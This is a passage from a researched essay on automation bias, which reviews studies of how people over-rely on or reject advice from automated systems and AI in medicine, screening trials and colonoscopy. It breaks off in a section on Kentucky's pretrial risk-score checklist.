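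Errors can also be hard to find simply because they are rare, even when no machine is involved. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. They had become used to answering "no" and gave up sooner. Someone checking a machine that is right 99 percent of the time does a similar search, with the machine's errors as the rare targets.

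Some of these misses may happen because people press "no" out of habit and notice the target a moment too late. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, they no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in a harder search modelled on luggage screening, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

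Further experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 suggested that rarity mainly moves the decision threshold. As misses rose, false alarms fell, so the volunteers had not become much worse at telling tools from other objects. The formula from Swets and colleagues also gives a stricter threshold for rare targets, unless a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as with a bomb in a suitcase or a wrong drug dose.

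### Rejecting good advice

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called relying too much on automation *misuse* and neglecting it when it would have helped *disuse*. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

Suppose a danger is present in 10 of 1,000 cases, and an alarm catches 9 of the 10 but also sounds in 5 percent of the harmless cases. It will sound about 58 times, and about 49 of those alarms will be false. An operator who starts to ignore it has correctly learned that most of its alarms are false. Whether she is right to ignore it depends on how much work it takes to check 58 alarms and how much harm the 9 dangers would do if she didn't respond.

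*Algorithm aversion* is harder to excuse, because people reject a machine that they could see is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, such as how well business students had done on their course, using the students' applications. A statistical model made the same forecasts more accurately. Participants then chose whether their pay for another round would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's.

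Participants who had not seen the model make forecasts were fairly willing to bet on it. Those who had seen its forecasts, including its mistakes, chose it less often, even when they had also seen the person's forecasts and knew that the model did better. They forgave the person's larger errors more easily than the model's smaller ones.

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked students to predict how well a human or an automated assistant would do in a search task. Most expected the automated assistant to do much better, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. But when the students later had to choose between relying on an assistant and relying on themselves, they were more likely to reject a useful automated assistant than a useful human one. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect other people to make mistakes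 but see a machine's mistake as a sign that it is broken.

Another reason participants in the forecasting experiments gave was that they thought people would learn from their mistakes and improve with practice, while the model would not. This is a reasonable belief about many statistical models, since a formula with fixed weights makes the same mistake every time. But being able to learn doesn't necessarily make a forecaster better, and the people in these experiments remained less accurate than the model.

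Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offered a third explanation, which is that people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad forecast and a very bad one. Suppose a model is always off by 4 points, while a person is exactly right half of the time and off by 10 points the other half. The person's average error is higher, at 5 points, but someone who mainly wants the chance of being exactly right will still prefer the person. This preference would lead people to reject the better forecaster most often in unpredictable fields such as medicine or crime, where no model comes close to perfect.

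Other experiments found people too ready to accept an algorithm's advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people numerical advice on questions such as how much a person in a photograph weighed. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Klingbeil and colleagues' participants also gave more weight to an AI's advice than to an expert's.

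People seem to start with a high opinion of a machine and lower it too far after seeing it make a mistake, which would explain part of the conflict between these findings. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes before they used its advice, and the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had not seen the model err were also willing to use it. Romeo and Conti likewise report that a system's failures, especially the first, can badly damage trust.

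The flight-simulation students probably kept following an aid they knew was fallible partly because rejecting it took more effort. They would have had to read the gauges themselves for more than an hour while steering, whereas a participant in a forecasting experiment could reject the model by ticking a box. The visibility of errors may matter too. A student who misses an event because the aid is silent doesn't notice that the aid has failed, so the failure can't lower her trust, whereas a forecast that turns out wrong is obvious. The same person could therefore overlook a machine's silent errors and still lose trust in it after an obvious one.

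Trust can also recover for poor reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted an automated aid more after being told why it might err, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. The explanation made the errors understandable but did not make them less frequent.

### When deference is a mistake

A person who is unsure of her answer and knows that the machine has usually been right has good reason to switch to the machine's answer. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that most apparent cases of strong automation bias are rational deference by people who lack confidence in themselves. On this view, the only true cases would be people who are sure that the machine is wrong and follow it anyway, and there may be hardly any such people.

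On one account, trust in a machine is justified when it matches how well the machine performs, including its limits in the situation at hand, regardless of the person's confidence. For example, a loan officer might judge an applicant with an irregular income creditworthy without being confident. The software rates her as high-risk, but he knows that its training data contained few people who live on short-term jobs. If he defers because the software has generally served him well, he ignores a specific reason to doubt it in this case.

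The reply is right that low confidence doesn't always excuse deference. It is less convincing where Jovchevski and colleagues diagnose bias from the outcomes of decisions, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. A run of similar decisions is better evidence. In an experiment they cite, by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), pathologists abandoned their own estimate for an AI's 67 times. Each switch may have seemed reasonable, but 38 of them hurt and 29 helped.

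Overrides can introduce errors as well as fix them, so an evaluation should count both. Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A checker reviews every answer and corrects 5 of the machine's 10 errors, but she also overrides 8 correct answers. The final score is 90 + 5 − 8, or 87. Although she caught half of the machine's errors, the decisions are less accurate than they would have been without her review.

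| Who checks the machine | Machine errors corrected, out of 10 | Correct answers overridden, out of 90 | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| The checker above | 5 | 8 | 87 |
| A more suspicious checker | 8 | 15 | 83 |
| A more selective checker | 3 | 1 | 92 |

Of the three checkers, only the selective one improves on the machine, despite catching the fewest of its errors. The suspicious checker catches the most errors but has the worst result, so an organisation that judged its checkers by how many machine errors they caught would promote that checker.

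The break-even point follows from a short calculation. Let *a* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. Then:

final accuracy = a + c × (1 − a) − w × a

Checking raises accuracy only if c / w is greater than a / (1 − a), where c and w are the shares of wrong and right answers that the checker overrides and a is the machine's accuracy. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, the checker must be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The checker in the example overrides 50 percent of wrong answers and about 9 percent of right ones, a ratio of only 5.6. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the ratio must exceed 99, so a checker who corrects half of the errors must override fewer than about 1 in 200 correct answers.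 This is the threshold formula from Swets and colleagues, with the machine's errors as the condition to detect and all harms treated as equal.

If some errors do more harm than others, 87 correct answers can be better than 90. Suppose that each of the five errors she corrected would have put a patient in hospital for two weeks, and that each of her eight wrong overrides puts a patient there for one week. Her overrides would save ten weeks in hospital and add eight. To judge whether she should have deferred, we need to know which errors she removed and which she introduced, as well as how many answers were correct.

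The flight-simulation results are close to this example. A student who always followed the aid would have got the 88 correctly prompted events right and the other 12 wrong. Students with the aid averaged 88.7 right, less than one event better, although the accurate gauges in front of them would have allowed a perfect score. They handled about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures correctly but got about 5 of the 88 correctly prompted events wrong. Some of those 5 errors were probably slow or clumsy reactions rather than deliberate overrides.

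Deferring to a machine is therefore a mistake when a person has, or could easily get, evidence about the particular case that makes her own answer more likely to be right than the machine's. Judging which answer is more likely to be right starts with the machine's average accuracy, but evidence such as the loan officer's can outweigh it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring can be rational, and that human intervention may even be undesirable, when a machine reliably outperforms people on a task they can't verify in a reasonable time.

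### Experts and paid volunteers

Much of this research tested people who had little stake in the task. The students in the flight simulation weren't pilots and took part for course credit. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that such design choices explain many of the contradictions in the field. Among the experiments they reviewed, clear evidence of automation bias came largely from online participants who did unfamiliar tasks for small payments, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Experiments in which professionals did something close to their normal work found weaker bias or none.

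One possible explanation for why people follow a machine's bad advice is that they have little motivation to check it. Online study participants earn more by finishing quickly, and accepting the machine's answer is the quickest way to finish. If so, their carelessness is weak evidence of how a doctor would act with a patient in front of her.

The difference between the two groups may reflect their tasks as much as the people, a weakness in the comparison that Ziadeh and Knoche partly acknowledge. Most of the experiments that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder and tend to increase reliance on the machine whoever makes them. The professionals more often answered questions they could check against the material in front of them, such as an image or a text. Researchers would have to give both groups the same task to separate the two effects, and few have done so.

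Some professionals have also shown strong effects. In a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, pilots faced a simulated engine fire. Of the pilots whose automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75 percent did so, compared with 25 percent of those who used a traditional checklist. In a later study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. On the attention account, experienced pilots have more reason to stop checking because they have seen the automation work thousands of times.

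Romeo and Conti's review found that experience can reduce overreliance without removing it, and that people with little professional experience and little understanding of AI are the most likely to be misled by explanations meant to help them. Explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. People who put more effort into verification were less complacent about wrong recommendations. The review can't show how common automation bias is, because they searched for studies of automation bias, overreliance and other cognitive biases. Their search would have been less likely to find experiments that found appropriate reliance and described it in other words.

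A weaker automation bias does not guarantee better decisions. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who regularly made forecasts at work. These professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result. If researchers had measured only how often people followed wrong advice, they would have rated the professionals as less biased.

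## How do doctors' errors change when AI advises them?

Doctors know their work far better than students in a flight simulation know theirs, and they have more reason to get it right. To learn how doctors respond to a machine's mistakes, researchers need cases in which they know the machine is wrong. Real systems make mistakes at unpredictable times, so many researchers plant the errors themselves.

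### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that were presented as an AI system's but did not come from a real one. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

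| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. When the suggestions were right, experience made little difference, and all three groups scored within three points of one another. A hospital whose software is nearly always right might therefore struggle to tell which of its radiologists could read mammograms well without it.

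Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion that put the mammogram in too high a category. A higher category generally means more suspicion of cancer, so these errors tend towards false positives.

The gap between the two columns overstates the damage from wrong advice, because it probably combines that damage with the benefit of correct advice. The two effects can't be separated, since every mammogram came with a suggestion and the radiologists' accuracy without one is unknown.

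*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Among the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the typical reader found 71 percent when working alone but only 39 percent with the AI. The extra misses are omission errors. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

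Bad advice may mislead doctors just as easily when it comes from a person as when it comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Klingbeil and colleagues found a strong effect only for the AI label, but their participants were predicting whether a stranger would cooperate. If the medical result holds, a hospital wouldn't solve the problem by replacing the software with a colleague who gives an opinion before the doctor has formed her own.

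In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to test how errors in AI advice affect doctors trained to be critical of it. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. As *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of the participants chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

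Physicians given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3 percent. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 percent. If the error-free recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the second group scored about 23 points lower in the three affected cases, twice the overall difference of 11.6.

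All 44 physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the training made them less likely to accept wrong advice. It shows only that they could still be misled afterward. The trial also had no group that worked without the chatbot, and the physicians who received some wrong recommendations may still have done better than they would have alone.

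### Switching sides and being pulled along

Researchers who plant errors in an AI's advice decide how often it is wrong and how badly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) instead gave 28 pathology experts a working AI system and relied on the errors it actually made.

The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

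An error in this percentage can affect a patient's treatment, because direct DNA sequencing of a tumour needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells and can produce a false negative with fewer. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted a case of automation bias whenever an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25 percent but the AI's estimate and the expert's aided estimate were both on the wrong side. These were the 38 harmful switches mentioned earlier, about 7 percent of the 560 aided estimates. The error was possible only where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, so its rate among those cases must be higher than 7 percent.

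They measured *anchoring* separately. Anchoring is the pull that a number exerts on a person's own estimate, whether or not it changes the decision. A statistical model of all 560 estimates gave approximately:

aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × expert's unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose an expert's unaided estimate is 20 percent, which is correct, and the AI's is 28 percent. Without its constant, the formula predicts an aided estimate of about 23 percent. The AI has made her estimate less accurate, but it is still on the right side of the line, so it does not count as automation bias. If the AI's estimate is 40 percent, hers moves to about 29 percent, which is on the wrong side of the line and does count as automation bias.

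Anchoring in this sense isn't always a mistake. Averaging two independent, equally accurate estimates is a good way to reduce error, and Rosbach and colleagues accept that giving advice about half the weight can be rational. More worryingly, the experts still shifted their estimates toward the AI's when the AI's were poor, although less strongly.

The ten-second limit raised the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias occurred in 19 cases with the limit and 19 without it, but the experts' average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 points without it. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

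With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But when their estimates crossed the 25 percent line, they moved to the wrong side more often than to the correct one. Both results are possible because correcting an estimate from 80 to 65 percent removes a large error without crossing the line, while a small change from 23 to 27 percent crosses it. A laboratory that mainly needs to know whether a sample is good enough to sequence would judge this AI less favourably than one that needs the percentage itself.

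All of the experts worked alone in the first round and with the AI in the second. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice, and some of the switches may have come from the ordinary variation in an expert's answers to the same image. Measuring these effects would have required a group that did both rounds without the AI.

The AI's estimate was already on the screen when the experts formed their second opinion, which may have increased its influence on them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. The students in Deutsch and Gerard's study likewise copied far fewer of the group's errors when they wrote down their own answers first.

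### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI because they use its good advice badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this with 227 radiologists who diagnosed chest X-rays remotely. They saw some X-rays alone and others with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each disease, or both. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the patients' histories.

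The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.85, and combining its predictions with a radiologist's in the best possible way would have raised this to 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' own estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

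On average, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI's advice when it gave a disease a very low probability, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the judgments of those who had been confident that the disease was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by comparing the radiologists with someone who updates a probability correctly. Such a person starts with her own odds that the disease is present and multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if he did not. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes an addition:

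log(odds after seeing the AI) = log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

If *b* is 1, the radiologist gives the AI's prediction the right weight. If *b* is greater than 1, she gives it too much, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation bias. If *b* is less than 1, she gives it too little, which they call *automation neglect*. The ratio must reflect only what the AI adds to what she already knows. If her judgment and the AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow on the same X-ray, part of the prediction repeats what she already knows.

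The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as though it were independent of their own reading.

An invented case shows how the mistakes combine. One patient in ten has a disease, so the odds before the X-ray are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 3, or a probability of 25 percent. The AI detects the same shadow and nothing else, and also reports 25 percent. This gives her no new information, so she should stay at 25 percent. If she treats the AI's report as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again and arrives at 50 percent. If she also gives it half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies by about 1.7 instead and arrives at 37 percent. In either case, if she orders more tests above 30 percent, she would order them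 needlessly, even though the AI's estimate matched her own.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving good advice too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse on the whole, because she still adjusts in the right direction, though not far enough. Double counting can make them worse because it can lead her to change an assessment she should have kept.

The correct diagnoses in this experiment were the combined opinions of five chest specialists, because few chest diseases have a definitive test. Several other ways of defining a correct answer gave similar results. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and extra pay for accuracy did not significantly change the results, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain them. But the AI dates from 2019 and covers only chest X-rays. Its predictions helped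 when they were confident, and a better AI might make confident predictions more often.

### Chatbots in vignettes and clinics

Doctors wasted more good advice in a trial of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. Sánchez reports that Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases using either ordinary reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on its own.

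Goh and colleagues proposed that the physicians may have asked poor questions, clung to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but they tested none of these explanations. Sánchez suggests another, that a diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on a scan. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, while a physician checking a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. This fits the evidence that people accept a machine's answers less critically when verification is hard, but it would also have to explain why the physicians in Goh's study apparently rejected good answers and those in Qazi's accepted bad ones. A physician who can't tell good advice from bad could do either, depending on how much she trusts the source.

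GPT-4 seems to have helped physicians a little with decisions about patient care. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about treatment and testing with or without the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes the improvement as modest.

Trials with written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic, such as questioning and examining patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations. To check whether physicians had simply adopted PreA's assessments, the researchers used a classifier to try to identify from the physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. It did little better than chance. They also found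 no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans between consultations with PreA alone and those without it.

The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot. It is good evidence against widespread copying, but a few bad decisions would barely change the notes as a whole. The comparison also can't show whether the physicians' decisions were right. If PreA had no effect on their diagnoses, it didn't add or remove any errors in them.

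### Screening 105,934 women

In the experiments with old scans and written cases, mistakes could not harm patients or expose doctors to malpractice claims. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, by contrast, tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it also marked suspicious findings. About 90 percent of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

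In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists did fewer readings with AI's help (46,345, compared with 83,231 in the control group) and found more cancers, Springer Medicine reports.

The researchers had to wait to count the cancers that the radiologists had missed, because these show up later among the *interval cancers*. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were already visible on the mammogram, while others grew later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results after two years of follow-up.

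| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed this as a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out a rate of interval cancers more than 20 percent above the control group's.

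It passed narrowly. The rate was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, p = 0.41).

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which correctly describes the trial, where 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group had interval cancers. A difference of 11 women is too small to show that AI would reduce interval cancers elsewhere. A non-inferiority trial can also show that the new method is better, but only if the whole confidence interval lies on the favourable side, and this trial's did not. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) nonetheless wrote of "significant decreases", and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction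 a clinically relevant improvement.

Lund University also announced larger reductions in interval cancers that were invasive (16 percent), large (19 percent) or aggressive (27 percent). These are encouraging because such cancers are the most dangerous to miss. But Gommers and colleagues report the reductions without a statistical test, and each reflects a difference of 10 to 16 women.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger (p = 0.031), but roughly two thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, so it doesn't mean that the AI prevented a similar share of interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which is 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 out of 6.76 in the control group. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still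 have been about 78 percent (6.4 out of 8.16).

Because the researchers assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the control group. Some of the additional cancers would probably have caused symptoms after the two years, and finding them early may have saved lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case diagnosing them was *overdiagnosis* and the women received treatment they did not need. Overdiagnosis doesn't lower specificity, because a cancer confirmed by biopsy counts as a correct detection. As Sánchez notes, MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

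Large screening programmes elsewhere have also found more cancers with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection in Denmark rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women for further tests. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or the periods may explain part of these results. Still, they make it less likely that the higher detection in MASAI was specific to Sweden or to the AI used there.

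### How AI can mislead readers and still find more cancers

Radiologists readily followed wrong AI advice in the experiments, but in the MASAI trial, screening with AI did at least as well as screening without it. One reason for the difference is that researchers planted errors in the experiments, which made wrong advice far more common than it usually is in breast screening.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) offers a more realistic error rate. It tested a Google AI on 115,973 past NHS mammograms and used 39 months of follow-up to learn which women had cancer. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1 percent and its specificity 94.3 percent, compared with 43.7 and 95.2 percent for the first human reader. The reported detection rates imply that about 17 in every 1,000 women had cancer. Among 1,000 women, the AI would miss about 8 cancers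 and flag about 56 healthy women, an error rate of roughly 6 percent. The planted suggestions were wrong for 30 percent of mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' main set and for half the cases in Qazi's second group.

The AI missed almost half of the cancers in this group, but its overall error rate was only 6 percent because nearly all of the women were healthy. It made slightly more errors overall than the first human reader but missed fewer cancers. The human reader would have missed about 10 cancers and flagged about 47 healthy women.

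Whether good AI advice can make up for bad advice depends on how often the advice is bad. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations. An ordinary AI raised their accuracy by a little over 4 percentage points compared with no AI, and a systematically biased one lowered it by about 9. On these figures, a mixture of the two would help on average as long as less than about 30 percent of the advice (4 out of 13) was biased. The share of bad advice was close to that threshold in Dratsch and colleagues' study and well above it in Qazi and colleagues'.

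The experimental results can't be applied to a hospital just by adjusting for how often the AI is wrong, because people may respond differently when errors are rare. According to the attention account, a radiologist whose AI is almost always right would check it less carefully, and could then follow an even larger share of its wrong suggestions than Dratsch and colleagues' participants did. But a real AI often errs on images that are hard for people too, so she would have got some of those cases wrong without it.

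The error rates that researchers plant in experiments are realistic for some medical programs. Sánchez describes a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Even a good AI can become less reliable in a new place. When the NHS researchers tried Google's system at 12 sites, the mammograms differed enough from the earlier ones that the system needed a new threshold.

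A radiologist can find more cancers overall with AI but miss some she would have found alone. Suppose 100 women have cancer, an AI marks 80 of the cancers, and a radiologist working alone finds 71 percent of cancers. With the AI, she finds 90 percent of the marked cancers, or 72. She finds only 39 percent of the 20 unmarked ones, or about 8, as the NHS readers did in the eye-tracking experiment. Her total rises from 71 to 80, but she would have found about 14 of the unmarked cancers without the AI, so about 6 women are worse off.

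A trial like MASAI would record the 9 additional cancers but could not identify the 6 women, because each woman was in only one group. An experiment in which the same readers see the same images with and without AI can reveal such losses, but not how often they would occur in a screening programme.

MASAI compared two radiologists with an arrangement in which most mammograms went to one radiologist plus the AI, while those with higher risk scores got a second reader. It did not compare a radiologist with AI to the same radiologist without it. The arrangement could therefore have succeeded despite some automation bias among the radiologists, if the AI's prompts and the extra attention to high-risk cases made up for it. Its success also depends on the equipment and the radiologists. Science Media Centre Spain points out that MASAI tested one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with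 moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect worse results from less experienced ones.

### Detecting less when the AI is off

Doctors used to working with AI may perform differently when it isn't available. Researchers have studied this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

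Doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in more colonoscopy patients while software marks possible growths on the video. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of such software. In the first, with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. In the second, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1 and 20.3 percent. The gain in the smaller trial came mostly from growths under 10 millimetres. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

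Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres. The procedures took place in the three months before AI became part of routine practice and the three months after. The study is the only direct evidence of lost skill that Sánchez's search found.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
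|---|---|---|---|
| Before routine use of AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After routine use of AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more patients than they did. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

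The study compares two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so anything else that changed between the periods could have caused the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the season may have mattered, or detection may already have been falling. Three months of earlier data is too little to rule out an existing decline. A stronger study would also follow similar centres without AI over the same months, or introduce AI at randomly chosen times. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, which seems right, because the drop is too large to dismiss but one study of 19 doctors can't show that AI caused it.

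If AI did cause the decline, the overall effect on patients depends on how often doctors use the software. Suppose it raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, about the smaller gain in the two trials, and routine use lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a whole would then benefit only if doctors used it in more than 40 percent of colonoscopies (0.4 × 9 = 0.6 × 6). With the larger gain of about 14 points, the threshold would be 30 percent. These calculations combine results from different countries and assume that the gain lasts. The gain might shrink if doctors' own ability declined, because the software can mark only what the camera shows, and the doctor steers the camera.

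The detection rate may have dropped because the doctors had become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when the software was off, or because they had become worse at spotting small growths. Doctors who had lost the habit of searching might recover it after a few days without the software, while those who had become worse at spotting growths would probably need practice. Budzyń and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, because both would lower the detection rate in the same way.

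## How do the errors of judges and caseworkers change when they see a risk score?

A judge who decides whom to jail before trial gets feedback only on the defendants she releases, whereas doctors can check many of their diagnoses later against a biopsy or the course of an illness. Many American courts now give judges a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Researchers call both outcomes *pretrial misconduct*. A false negative means releasing someone who goes on to commit misconduct, and a false positive means jailing someone who would not have.

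### How a score becomes a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home without paying or must stay in jail until he deposits a sum called *money bail*. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay his $7,500 bail. Even a few days in jail can make a defendant lose his job, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

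Kentucky's pretrial services agency built its score by running a regression on the state's own court records. This statistical method estimates how strongly each fact about past defendants was associated with misconduct. The resulting checklist, which an official could add up by hand, was in use from March 2011 to mid-2013.

| Points | Fact about the defendant |
|---|---|
| 7 | Faces a new charge while another case is pending |
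| 3 | Has a conviction for felony escape |
| 2 each | Has no verified local address for the past year; has an active warrant for missing court, or missed court before; has misdemeanour convictions; has a history of drug or alcohol abuse |
| 1 each | Has no verified means of support; faces a serious felony charge; missed court on a criminal traffic charge; has felony convictions; has convictions for violence; is on probation or parole for a felony |

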